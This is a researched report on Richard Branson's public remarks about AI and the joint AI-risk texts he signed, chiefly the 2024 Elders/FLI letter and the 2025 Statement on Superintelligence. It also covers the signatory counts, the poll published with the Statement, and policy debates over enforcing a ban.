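# Richard Branson's public statements on AI risk and the Superintelligence Statement

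## Who Branson is and what he has said about AI in his own words

Sir Richard Branson, born in 1950, is the British businessman who founded the Virgin Group. He left school at 15 and started a magazine. Virgin began in 1970 as a mail-order record company and later expanded into travel, media and financial services, according to Porchlight's *About Richard Branson*, a bookseller's biography. He has also campaigned for decades, notably against the death penalty and punishing people for taking drugs. Since 2024 he has signed three joint texts on the dangers of AI: an open letter of February 2024 on threats to humanity, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 and the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. His own remarks on AI go back to 2017 and are mostly about jobs, working hours and human talent.

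One of the two organisations behind the 2024 letter is The Elders, a group of former leaders and human rights figures. Branson and the musician Peter Gabriel took the idea for the group to Nelson Mandela, who launched it in 2007. Branson is not himself an Elder, so what the group publishes on AI is not a statement by him. When the letter came out, Look to the Stars, a site that covers celebrity charity work, listed him among the business leaders who had joined the Elders in signing it. The other organisation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a US non-profit that, according to the technology site TechSpot, tries to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from large-scale risks.

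Two terms recur in the texts Branson signed and in the debate around them. Superintelligence means AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so a program that only beats everyone at chess does not qualify. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. Mass unemployment does not normally count as one, because a society can recover from it. Nearly everything Branson has said about AI in his own voice concerns recoverable harms rather than existential risks.

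### Jobs and basic income, 2017 and 2018

Branson came to AI through welfare policy. On 14 August 2017 he published a blog post about universal basic income, a regular payment that a state makes to everyone whether or not they work. He had visited Finland, where the government was paying 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in place of other benefits and kept paying them if they found a job. He liked that people could accept low-paid work without fear of losing support. BIEN (2017), a network that studies and promotes basic income, reported that he had also discussed the idea with The Elders. He came away from that discussion impressed by the self-esteem such a payment could give people. Technology made the idea more urgent to him. In a passage quoted by UPI (2017), he wrote that innovation would create a lot of wealth, but that there was "a real danger it could also reduce the amount of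 jobs".

He went further that October in an interview with Business Insider Nordic at a business conference in Helsinki. Lucchesi's article *Richard Branson*, in the magazine Inverse, reproduces the main remarks. Branson said AI was "a challenge to the world" because it might take many jobs away, and that entrepreneurs had to create new ones. If AI also generated much more wealth, he said, the least a country could do was put a lot of it into a safety net for everybody.

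In Branson's argument, entrepreneurs replace some of the lost jobs, and the state supports the people whose jobs are not replaced. That support depends on the state being able to collect the money. In the remarks Lucchesi quotes, Branson did not name a tax or a level of payment, and he did not say how a country would fund its safety net if the profits from AI went to companies based elsewhere. The last of these omissions is serious for most countries.

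He repeated the position twice in 2018. In February he told CNN (2018) that basic income "will come about one day" and recommended that cities start experimenting with it, which CNN presented as his answer to job losses from AI. CNN also reported critics' objections that a basic income does not address weak wage growth and undermines the idea that people earn money by working. That summer he told the New York Times, as Business Insider reported, that "with artificial intelligence coming along, there needs to be a basic income". He also said that Europe and America should both introduce one, which went further than the experiments he had recommended in February.

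Between those two interviews, Fenwick Elliott (2018) interviewed Branson for the Telegraph and asked about the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that humanity's only hope was to colonise another planet. "Personally I wouldn't be so bleak as to say that," Branson replied. He thought people could protect the Earth with technology, much of which already existed, and he called it a mistake to get distracted by the thought of escaping to Mars. His examples were climate change, rainforest and fish stocks. Although the question was not about AI, his answer is the nearest thing to a personal view on existential risk among his remarks of these years. He was optimistic that people could deal with the danger, which he regarded as real, if they got on with the work.

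In the same interview he doubted that robot staff in hotels would catch on. He argued that if every airline used robot servers, nothing would distinguish British Airways from Virgin, because their planes are the same and only the people differ.

### The argument for a shorter working week

Branson's most developed piece on automation is *The way we all work is going to change*, dated 12 December 2018 (Branson, 2018). He starts from a premise he credits to Google co-founder Larry Page and others, that there will be fewer jobs for people as technology progresses. He mentions driverless cars, drones and, eventually, pilotless planes. He concedes that this sounds like bad news but says it need not be "if governments and businesses are clever". He says people could take three-day or even four-day weekends, and more of them could share jobs. They would need to earn "the same or even more" for the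 shorter week so that they could afford the extra leisure. He calls this a difficult balancing act and says that it can be done.

Whether it can depends first on productivity. Suppose a worker makes 100 units in a five-day week and earns £500, a wage cost of £5 per unit. If the worker drops to four days at the same pace and weekly pay, output falls to 80 units and the wage cost rises to £6.25 per unit. To bring it back to £5, the worker has to make 25 units a day instead of 20, a gain of 25 per cent. A three-day week, which is what a four-day weekend leaves, requires a gain of about 67 per cent. Paying "even more", as Branson puts it, would raise both figures. He doesn't estimate how much automation will add to output per worker, or by when.

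The argument is weaker on who would benefit from the productivity gain, if it arrives. An employer whose staff have become 25 per cent more productive can give everyone Friday off, keep the five-day week and sell more, or dismiss a fifth of the staff and keep the savings. Branson's own premise that jobs will decline implies that many employers will choose dismissal. Firms will adopt the shorter week only if they have a reason to cut hours instead of jobs.

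Branson's reason is that flexibility helps a company keep good employees and attract new ones. That is true when workers are hard to find, but the argument gets weaker as jobs become scarce, because people who fear for their jobs will accept a five-day week. As evidence, he points to Virgin Management, which lets its staff choose how, when and where they work. But that is different from working fewer hours on full pay, and he gives no example of that.

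Branson suggests only one specific task for governments, which could pay for workers to learn the technical skills the new market needs in exchange for public service. He does not ask for a legal limit on hours or any rule on pay, and he does not mention the basic income he had been recommending only months earlier. The omission is odd, since a shorter week helps people who still have a job and a basic income would extend help to those who don't. Without a basic income, the 2018 plan offers little to the people who would lose their jobs under his premise, apart from retraining and whatever job-sharing opens up.

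Branson also has a business interest here. Virgin sells flights, hotel rooms and entertainment, and people with long weekends and no cut in pay would buy more of all three. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it helps explain why he thinks people must be able to afford their spare time.

### Human skills, 2023 and 2024

After ChatGPT brought AI into ordinary offices, Branson shifted from discussing the number of jobs to discussing the kind of thinking he believes machines cannot do. On 25 April 2023 Branson, who is dyslexic, announced a campaign film that Virgin had made with Made By Dyslexia, an advocacy group led by Kate Griggs. In *AI aggregates, but dyslexia innovates*, Branson (2023) calls the rise of AI "truly remarkable" and describes the technology as a possible co-pilot for dyslexic people. He argues that AI gathers what is already known, whereas dyslexic people tend to be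 strong in lateral thinking, complex problem solving and communication, which AI cannot replace.

Branson supports the claim with his own career. He writes that an AI system asked how to expand a brand that owns a record company gives valuable advice that lacks creative instinct. He says he would never have gone from records to an airline without intuition and a taste for risk. This is one case, told by the person whose gamble succeeded, and it leaves out everyone who followed a similar instinct and went bankrupt. A year later, he described a failure of his own, recalling how he took on Coca-Cola with Virgin Cola and lost.

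The post also cites a survey by Made By Dyslexia and Randstad Enterprise, part of the recruitment company Randstad. Of the dyslexic people surveyed, 72 per cent saw AI tools such as ChatGPT as a vital starting point for projects and ideas. Among human resources staff, 66 per cent believed they had support structures for dyslexia in place, yet only 16 per cent of dyslexic people felt supported at work, and 14 per cent of dyslexic employees thought their workplace understood the value of dyslexic thinking. Branson gives no sample size or question wording, and he uses the figures to introduce a training course from the same group. The 66 and 16 per cent figures also measure different things, since a firm can have a support scheme that its staff find useless. The 72 per cent figure shows that many dyslexic people like using AI, which has no bearing on whether AI can innovate.

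In *Ask Richard*, his first newsletter of 2024, Branson (2024) answered a reader who asked why technology so often fails to make people happier. He advised taking breaks, getting outdoors, and choosing technology that frees up time over technology that "takes us into rabbit holes and alienates us". He called ChatGPT a helpful tool and suggested giving it more mundane tasks, but said it "shouldn't replace human discussions and debates". In February he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership on existential threats*, which placed ungoverned AI alongside nuclear weapons and pandemics.

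That June, Branson was a guest on the psychologist Adam Grant's podcast, where AI came up only because he had spent 27 hours recording his autobiography. In TED's *Richard Branson on saying yes now and figuring it out later* (2024), he says people had told him that AI could do the reading. He refused because he wanted listeners, including his grandchildren, to know that it was really him, and he thought this would matter more as AI spread. Grant also asked him for a prediction a couple of decades ahead. Branson, who had signed a letter on existential threats four months earlier, talked about cheap clean energy and avoiding the worst of climate change but did not mention AI.

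His last newsletter of 2024 is the fullest statement of his outlook since the dyslexia campaign. It appeared on LinkedIn, according to the software vendor AutogenAI's blog post *Richard Branson Urges Business to Embrace AI and Reap the Rewards* (2025), and an African technology news site reprinted it under his byline. In *What defines a successful entrepreneur in an uncertain, AI-driven world*, Branson (2024) tells readers to treat change as opportunity, try new tools and learn new skills. He admits that technology does not come naturally to him but says he loves experimenting with AI. His final advice is to "keep the human in the loop".

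Branson uses that phrase differently from writers on AI safety, who usually mean that a person can check or stop what an automated system does. He writes that AI cannot visit your hotel, test your products or truly understand human emotion, so a business should leave the administrative work to AI and keep people for creativity and human contact. He adds that AI can only give you data that already exists in the world. As a general description that is wrong, because language models also produce text, code and solutions that nobody had written down before. Somebody who believed it without reservation would have little cause to worry about superintelligence, but within a year Branson had signed a call to prohibit its development.

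### Virgin's company policy

The Virgin Group has published its own position on AI, which is easy to mistake for Branson's. *Why people power is at the heart of Virgin’s AI revolution* is written in the company's voice and has no Branson byline. All staff at the group's headquarters have access to ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, under a policy on their use. Recruiters use AI to write job adverts and interview questions but not to screen applicants. A person reads every application, partly so that software does not reject people with a criminal conviction or a gap in their CV.

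The article shares Branson's theme that machines should free people for what only people can do. It also offers a small test of his 2018 argument. Virgin Voyages, the group's cruise line, uses an AI "digital human" called ViVi to handle complex customer queries, and inquiries have since fallen by 20 per cent, the same share of the working week that a three-day weekend would take. Virgin says the change frees staff to concentrate on conversations where empathy matters most, which means they spend the saved time on other work. The article doesn't mention shorter hours or higher pay.

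### No explanation for the signatures

Branson's name was in the headlines when the Statement on Superintelligence came out, including that of Nolan's (2025) same-day Fortune report, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. Three web searches and two searches of news collections found no explanation from him, then or since, of why he signed it or either of the other two texts. They also found no remarks of his own from 2025 or 2026 on superintelligence, the dangers of AI or its regulation. The searches did not directly check his X and LinkedIn accounts or the index of his blog, and they covered his 2026 interviews only thinly, so they could well have missed a short post.

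He did speak publicly about other subjects. Fortune's *Richard Branson* page, which collects the magazine's stories about him, includes his comments on Donald Trump's tariffs and the West's loss of trust in America in 2025, and on his morning routine in 2026. None of its headlines between June 2024 and November 2026 concerns his views on AI. This is only weak evidence that he said nothing about AI, because the page also omits Fortune's own story about the Statement.

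The best clue to Branson's motive is indirect and concerns only the first text he signed, the February letter. In June 2024, Grant asked him which leader he admired, and he chose Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland and one of the Elders, who had signed the letter with him. He told TED's listeners that he had never known anybody work so hard on the world's problems, and he named nuclear disarmament, climate change, women's rights and the loss of species. He may have signed because he trusted her and the Elders, a group he had helped to create, but he has not said so, and he did not mention AI among those problems.

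## The 2024 letter from The Elders and the Future of Life Institute

The letter that Branson signed alongside Robinson came out on 15 February 2024, just before the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of politicians, diplomats and military leaders. It names the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI as threats to humanity. Its main complaint is that too many politicians prefer short-term fixes and lack the will or ability to do more. Half the world's adults faced elections that year, and the signatories instead wanted candidates to show "long-view leadership".

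### What the signatories asked for

The letter sets out five principles for such leaders: thinking beyond short political cycles, accepting that lasting answers need compromise, showing compassion for all people, upholding the international rule of law, and offering hope in a shared future. Almost any politician could agree to all five, and none is specific to AI.

The signatories make four policy requests in one sentence. Governments could agree on funding for the move to clean energy, resume arms control talks, conclude a fair pandemic treaty, and begin setting up worldwide rules for AI so that it becomes "a force for good, not a runaway risk". The AI request is the hardest to check, because a single conference might count as a start, whereas anyone can see whether governments have resumed arms control talks or concluded a pandemic treaty. The signatories do not say which AI systems the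 rules should cover or which institution should set or enforce them, and they do not ask for a pause or ban.

Both organisations behind the letter had made stronger demands a year earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The Elders had asked for a treaty and a new international agency. Their joint letter contains neither demand, which presumably made it easier for a wide range of people to sign.

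A signer did not have to believe that AI was very dangerous, since the signatories write that "we do not yet know how significant" its risks will be. Someone who used ChatGPT every day and thought superintelligence impossible could consistently have signed, so Branson's enthusiasm for AI is no evidence that he signed carelessly. The letter's optimism also resembles his own. He told the Telegraph in 2018 that people already had much of the technology they needed to protect the Earth, and the signatories write that the knowledge and resources to deal with all four threats exist.

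### Who signed, and how the press used Branson's name

The Elders (2024) listed the main signatories in two groups. The first consists of 13 Elders, two of them emeritus. The second consists of co-signatories, including Branson, who is listed as "Founder, Virgin Group, United Kingdom". Others in this group include the former British prime minister Gordon Brown, Peter Gabriel, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible.

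Duncan's *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity* reported more than 130 signatories on publication day. The Elders' *What is long-view leadership and why are Elders calling for it?* later reported that over 150 public figures and experts from nearly 60 countries had signed. Members of the public could also sign, and the total was 2,672 by 3 September 2026. The 2023 letter calling for a pause had 31,810 signatures, about twelve times as many.

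Duncan, writing in The National, led with Gordon Brown and mentioned Branson further down, but other outlets put Branson first. CNBC's story survives as a Newsio repost, *Richard Branson and Oppenheimer’s grandson urge action to stop AI* (2024), whose full headline also mentions climate "catastrophe". A hurried reader could think Branson wanted to stop AI, which the letter does not propose. In Entrepreneur magazine, Rella wrote in *Richard Branson Signs Open Letter* that he had joined business people calling for "regulation and caution". That is also stronger than the letter, which mentions only governance. Rella noted that Branson had long been a fan of the technology, and quoted his dyslexia campaign from the year before.

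None of these stories includes a comment from Branson on the letter. Business Insider's *Richard Branson and Oppenheimer's grandson among those warning about future AI risks* (2024) reported that his representatives had not immediately answered a request for comment. The reporter had asked outside normal working hours, so the lack of an immediate reply is not strong evidence that Branson declined to comment.

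### AI beside climate change and nuclear war

Critics had already attacked this kind of grouping. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) objected that the statement exaggerated the technology's power, and that leaders of AI companies could happily sign it because it avoided any concrete action that might limit those companies. The magazine also said that such warnings distract from harms that people can already observe, such as propaganda and bias.

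The charge of exaggeration partly fits the 2024 letter. Its signatories give examples of visible damage from three of the threats: a changing climate, a pandemic that killed millions, and wars in which leaders have openly raised the use of nuclear weapons. They give none for AI, and they admit that they do not know how large its risks are. Yet two sentences later they refer to "these existential threats" without excluding AI. It is unclear whether they consider AI an existential threat or something that might become one.

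The grouping blurred the message. Nunwick (2024), in *AI could pose ‘grave danger’ to the world, warns open letter*, applied the phrase "grave danger" to AI, but the signatories had used it about the state of the world as a whole.

One of the two organisations' reasons for treating the four threats together is political. They argue that the same short-term thinking makes all four worse and that no country can deal with any of them alone. Robinson answered the worry about neglecting present harms by saying that long-view leadership also means "delivering solutions for people struggling now". That is a fair reply for the letter as a whole, although it does not mention any present harm from AI.

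Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads FLI, gave CNBC a more technical reason. People have usually made technology safe by learning from accidents, he said, inventing the car first and the seatbelt later. Once a technology is powerful enough, a single mistake may do too much damage for that method to work. Engineers have to work out beforehand what could go wrong, as they did for the moon landings. He applied this argument to nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and increasingly powerful AI.

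Tegmark's argument is a good reason to group AI with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. It applies less well to climate change, where the damage builds up over decades and governments can correct their policies along the way. If the world can't risk learning from an accident with advanced AI, somebody has to test or restrict the systems before release, but the signatories do not ask for that. Grouping the threats made sense as an appeal for international cooperation, but it left the request on AI with very little content.

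### The Elders' own positions, 2023 to 2026

The Elders have been more specific elsewhere. None of the words below are Branson's.

The Elders first called for global governance of AI at the end of May 2023, after a meeting in South Korea mentioned in the Connaught Telegraph's *Members of The Elders to discuss risks to global security* (2023). They wrote that without proper global regulation, the speed of progress "poses an existential threat to humanity". They modelled their proposal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries comply with it. They wanted one or more countries to ask, through the UN General Assembly, for the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, to draft a treaty setting up an international AI safety agency. The Elders explained how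 governments could start this process, but not what the agency could inspect or forbid.

The Elders kept to this position after the joint letter. In 2024 they made short films with FLI, one for each of the four threats. The Elders' *Long-view leadership* lists two experts for the film on ungoverned AI. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Kate Kallot founded Amini, a company working on Africa's shortage of environmental data. Later that year governments and companies met at an AI summit in Seoul, where the companies made voluntary safety commitments. Robinson, then Chair of The Elders, responded in a statement published by the group that voluntary agreements were not enough. She asked for binding rules agreed worldwide and repeated the call for an international AI safety body.

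On 31 October 2024 The Elders (2024) announced that Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, had replaced Robinson as Chair. She remained a member, and in September 2025 both signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in those roles. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit everywhere, with robust enforcement. The organisers gave examples, such as letting a machine decide on nuclear launches, but left the final list to negotiation.

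Robinson therefore held no office in the group when she made her sharpest remark on AI a month later. She had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, as had Branson. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's launch announcement, which its website now dates to March 2026, quotes her as saying that AI offers great promise for human rights, equality and the environment, but that the pursuit of superintelligence "threatens to undermine the very foundations of our common humanity". This was her own reason for signing, not a joint statement by The Elders, and Branson's signature does not show that he shares it.

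In 2026 the group's language varied with the occasion. On 27 March The Elders published *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, by five Elders, including Robinson and Santos, and 11 experts. They identified three urgent areas: military use, human rights and the rule of law, and the environmental impact of data centres. They wrote that "AI is here to stay" and warned of catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks, but did not mention superintelligence.

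Four months later, Santos and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese doctor who had become an Elder since co-signing the 2024 letter, went much further. At a meeting of Nobel laureates at the Vatican, they signed a declaration, reproduced in The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), that calls for a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development". It also says that nobody should let AI systems improve themselves without human involvement unless people can monitor and stop the process. In his speech there, *AI must be developed and governed in the interests of humanity*, Santos gave another reason for linking AI with nuclear weapons. Militaries are building AI into nuclear command systems, he said, and no existing nuclear agreement takes account of it.

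On 21 September 2026 The Elders published at least eight principles on AI for national leaders. They accused governments of failing to protect people from "existential and other threats" and urged the United States and China to start negotiating common safety standards. But they wrote that the goal of cooperation "is not to slow progress", and did not explain how this fits with the slowdown their Chair had endorsed in July. The two are hard to reconcile unless The Elders regard a slowdown as a temporary safety measure and "progress" as something broader. The institution they want has also become less definite. In 2023 they wanted an agency created by treaty, whereas their programme page, *Artificial Intelligence*, refers to working towards "a global norm-setting body".

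### What governments did about AI

The letter pointed to the UN Summit of the Future in September 2024 as the moment to change direction. At the summit, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that proposed an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The Elders welcomed both proposals that October but still wanted "meaningful and enforceable regulation".

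The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the panel's 40 experts assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, while the dialogue gives governments a place to discuss policy and build consensus. Neither can impose rules on countries or companies. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel to a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The letter may have added some public pressure, but there is no evidence that it led to the panel.

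The United States, whose cooperation matters most, opposed even this modest arrangement. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the Assembly approved the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Since the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China, rules that the United States rejects would miss many of the most powerful systems.

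The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues report in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that the panel released its preliminary report there, with evidence of human rights violations and growing harm to women and children. The Secretary-General announced a pledge on child safety and a global fund for AI, among other initiatives. Bengio, who had signed the 2024 letter and now co-chaired the panel, said that the world lacked the right tools for governing AI, nationally or internationally (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026).

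Governments have done what the wording of the letter Branson signed asked on AI, because they have started to build something, but they have not met the standard The Elders set in 2023, since there is no treaty or safety agency. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, say it is progress that 170 countries found some common ground in Geneva. They still want independent tests of new AI systems before release. They also want a formal way for the scientific panel's evidence to reach the diplomats before the next round in May 2027, because the scientists and negotiators currently work separately.

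## The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, twenty months after its letter with The Elders, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a shorter text with a much stronger demand. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be built safely and kept controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in".

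The statement consists of a short preamble and a one-sentence demand. According to the preamble, AI tools may improve health and prosperity, but companies also aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. This has raised fears that people will lose their economic role, freedom and control, and concerns about national security risks and even human extinction. The preamble ends with FLI's aim of creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

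An engineer or politician who privately dislikes the race to build superintelligence may say nothing for fear of being alone. A long public list of names reduces that fear by making the opposition common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows about it and knows that everybody else does too. This is probably why FLI kept the demand short and sought signatures from people who agree on little else.

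### What would lift the prohibition

Both conditions have to hold, so the prohibition would stay if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but most people did not want it. Meeting both conditions would not oblige anyone to lift the prohibition, because the statement sets only the earliest point at which that could happen. A government could still keep the ban for some other reason, such as unemployment.

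The signatories want scientific agreement that superintelligence "will be" built safely, which is a stricter condition than agreement that it could be. A scientist might accept that a reliable method of control exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it.

The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify who would decide whether its conditions are met or who would enforce the ban. It also leaves open whether scientists who work for AI companies count towards the consensus, and whether 70 per cent agreement would be broad enough. Public buy-in could be measured by a poll, an election or a referendum, in one country or in all of them.

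It is also unclear where "development" begins, and this may be the hardest gap to fill. A company training a somewhat larger model than its last cannot be sure beforehand what the model will be able to do, so it could develop superintelligence without knowing it was breaking the rule.

The Statement defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but Hardin's press release for FLI lowers this to "most" tasks. A system that outperformed everyone on two thirds of these tasks would meet only the press release's definition, so a ban based on it would apply sooner. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) described a ban on research that "could lead to" superintelligence, which might cover much ordinary AI research.

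### How FLI and the press used Branson's name

Branson was an initial signatory, and FLI listed him fifth, after three computer scientists and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and just ahead of Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the top ten names from the list in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) named Branson in its first sentence, between Prince Harry and Bannon.

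In the press release, Hardin calls Branson and Wozniak "business trailblazers" but quotes neither, though he quotes 11 other signatories, including Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry and Mary Robinson. The release therefore shows that Branson signed, but not which of the several dangers listed in the preamble worried him. Economic obsolescence is close to what he said about jobs in 2017 and 2018, whereas human extinction is far from anything he has said about AI. Signing was also consistent with his enthusiasm for ChatGPT, since the preamble praises AI tools and the prohibition does not cover them.

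Six weeks later, on 4 December, the podcast *The Diary Of A CEO* released *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an interview with Stuart Russell, who had also signed the Statement. In the introduction, listeners hear that "over 850 experts" had signed, including "leaders like Richard Branson" and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his research. Counting Branson among the experts lent the Statement a kind of authority he does not have, since his expertise is in starting companies. FLI had more carefully described the signatories as "experts and public figures".

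### How many people signed

Reports from the first weeks give several signatory counts besides 850. On launch day, AFP reported more than 700 and Nolan, in Fortune, reported more than 1,000, while FLI announced over 15,000 later the same day. The low figures probably cover prominent people who signed early, and the high one probably includes members of the public. Mowshowitz saw 32,214 names when he wrote his post. FLI's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, which its archive dates to 1 November, gave a total of almost 65,000. A month later, FLI's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) reported more than 120,000.

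Two FLI web pages give conflicting totals. The Statement's site shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition by the campaign group Ekō, while FLI's list of open letters shows 134,015. The smaller number falls between the November and December newsletter figures, so it is almost certainly an old count from November 2025. The larger number is the better figure, though it may be out of date too. It already appeared in a copy of an FLI page stored on 12 February 2026 and had not changed by 3 September, so either people had stopped signing or FLI had stopped updating the count. It is still about fifty times the total for the 2024 letter.

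### The poll and the "95 per cent"

FLI published a US poll alongside the Statement. The consultancy Bryson Gillette ran the poll online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports answers from 2,000 adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points for the whole sample.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s summary *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) begins with three results. Only 5 per cent of respondents supported what FLI calls the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Robust regulation was more popular, with 73 per cent in favour and 12 per cent against. Sixty-four per cent opposed building superhuman AI, either permanently or until it is proven safe and controllable.

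The 64 per cent combines the 30 per cent of respondents who wanted nobody ever to build superhuman AI and the remaining 34 per cent or so who would allow it once developers had shown that it was safe. The latter view is close to the Statement's first condition. People who wanted a permanent ban would presumably prefer the Statement to no ban at all, but a scientific consensus would not satisfy them.

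Tegmark went further in the press release, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He reached this figure by subtracting from 100 the 5 per cent who chose to have the technology developed "as quickly as possible", but not everyone else was against a race. Bryson Gillette describes 16 per cent of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI, a group that also includes those who would leave its development to normal business processes. Tegmark therefore counted as opponents about 11 per cent who did not ask for maximum speed but were content with the usual way of doing business, in which companies compete. He also counted another 16 per cent who were "ambiguous" and about 4 per cent who fell into none of Bryson Gillette's groups.

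A more defensible summary is that opponents of developing superhuman AI under current conditions outnumbered supporters four to one, 64 per cent to 16. That majority is large enough that the exaggeration was unnecessary. FLI's phrase "status quo" has a similar weakness, because a reader could reasonably take it to mean normal business processes.

The wording of the poll may also have affected the answers. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as exceeding the best human performance "across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. That summary is balanced, but the description added that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, which is likely to alarm people. Respondents then rated a list of benefits and a list of risks, including extinction.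 The answers show what Americans think after a short briefing on a subject many had probably thought little about.

Some of the opinions seem weakly held. Respondents rated several approaches to AI separately, so they could support more than one. Besides the 73 per cent who supported slow, heavily regulated development, 64 per cent supported an immediate pause, the same percentage as for the question on superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette also asked about unrestricted development. 39 per cent of people who use AI every day and 52 per cent of those who work in AI supported it, far more than the 5 per cent who wanted development to go as fast as possible.

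In the poll, 72 per cent of people who scored well on a test of what AI can already do were "not bought in" to superhuman AI, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored badly. But supporters of superhuman AI were more likely than other adults to describe their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert. Teaching people about AI might therefore reduce public support for superhuman AI, while wider use of AI at work might increase it.

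### Whether the text is too vague to enact

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, called the Statement counterproductive. In the argument that followed, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball said that any actual policy based on the Statement "would not feel nice to sign". He said he would have kept quiet about a plain declaration that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the promise to lift the ban after proof of safety, because he could not see how researchers would find that proof if the ban also stopped their experiments.

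Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anybody had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to put into practice. Ball is right about that, because an inspector can walk into a factory and see children, whereas nobody has a test that identifies a superintelligence before it exists. Tegmark's point still holds, because he needed only to show that people may oppose something before they have drafted the law against it.

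Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, reads it narrowly. He places it between two texts from 2023, FLI's pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning. In his view, the signatories ask only that nobody take a step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under anything like present conditions, so ordinary AI work could continue. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, had called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter, although he did not expect even human-level AI soon. Mowshowitz points out that if Krishnan was right about the timing, the ban would have had almost no effect for years.

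Russell also denied that he wanted to stop AI. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he said in the press release, calling it a proposal to require adequate safety measures, although the Statement itself uses the word "prohibition". When *The Diary Of A CEO* asked whether he would press a button that stopped all progress in AI, he said "Not yet". The Statement's first condition resembles drug regulation, since a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it, and nobody calls that a ban on drugs. The second condition is different. A regulator does not keep a safe drug off the market because most people dislike the idea of it, but the Statement would keep an unpopular superintelligence illegal however safe it was.

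### Enforcement and the problem of rivals

A ban in one country might let another take the lead, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues accept in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic if companies build it with present methods, and they presented their plan at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China, which would then press all other countries to join.

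The plan would limit the computation used to train AI models, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The agreement would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. To check compliance, governments would locate the world's specialised AI chips and inspect how their owners use them. Anyone keeping more than 16 top-end chips together (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to house them in a monitored facility.

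A limit of this kind weakens over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If a model takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations today, nine times the limit, an equally capable one would need 10²⁴ in two years and be legal. The researchers therefore also want to ban research that would make general AI more capable, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

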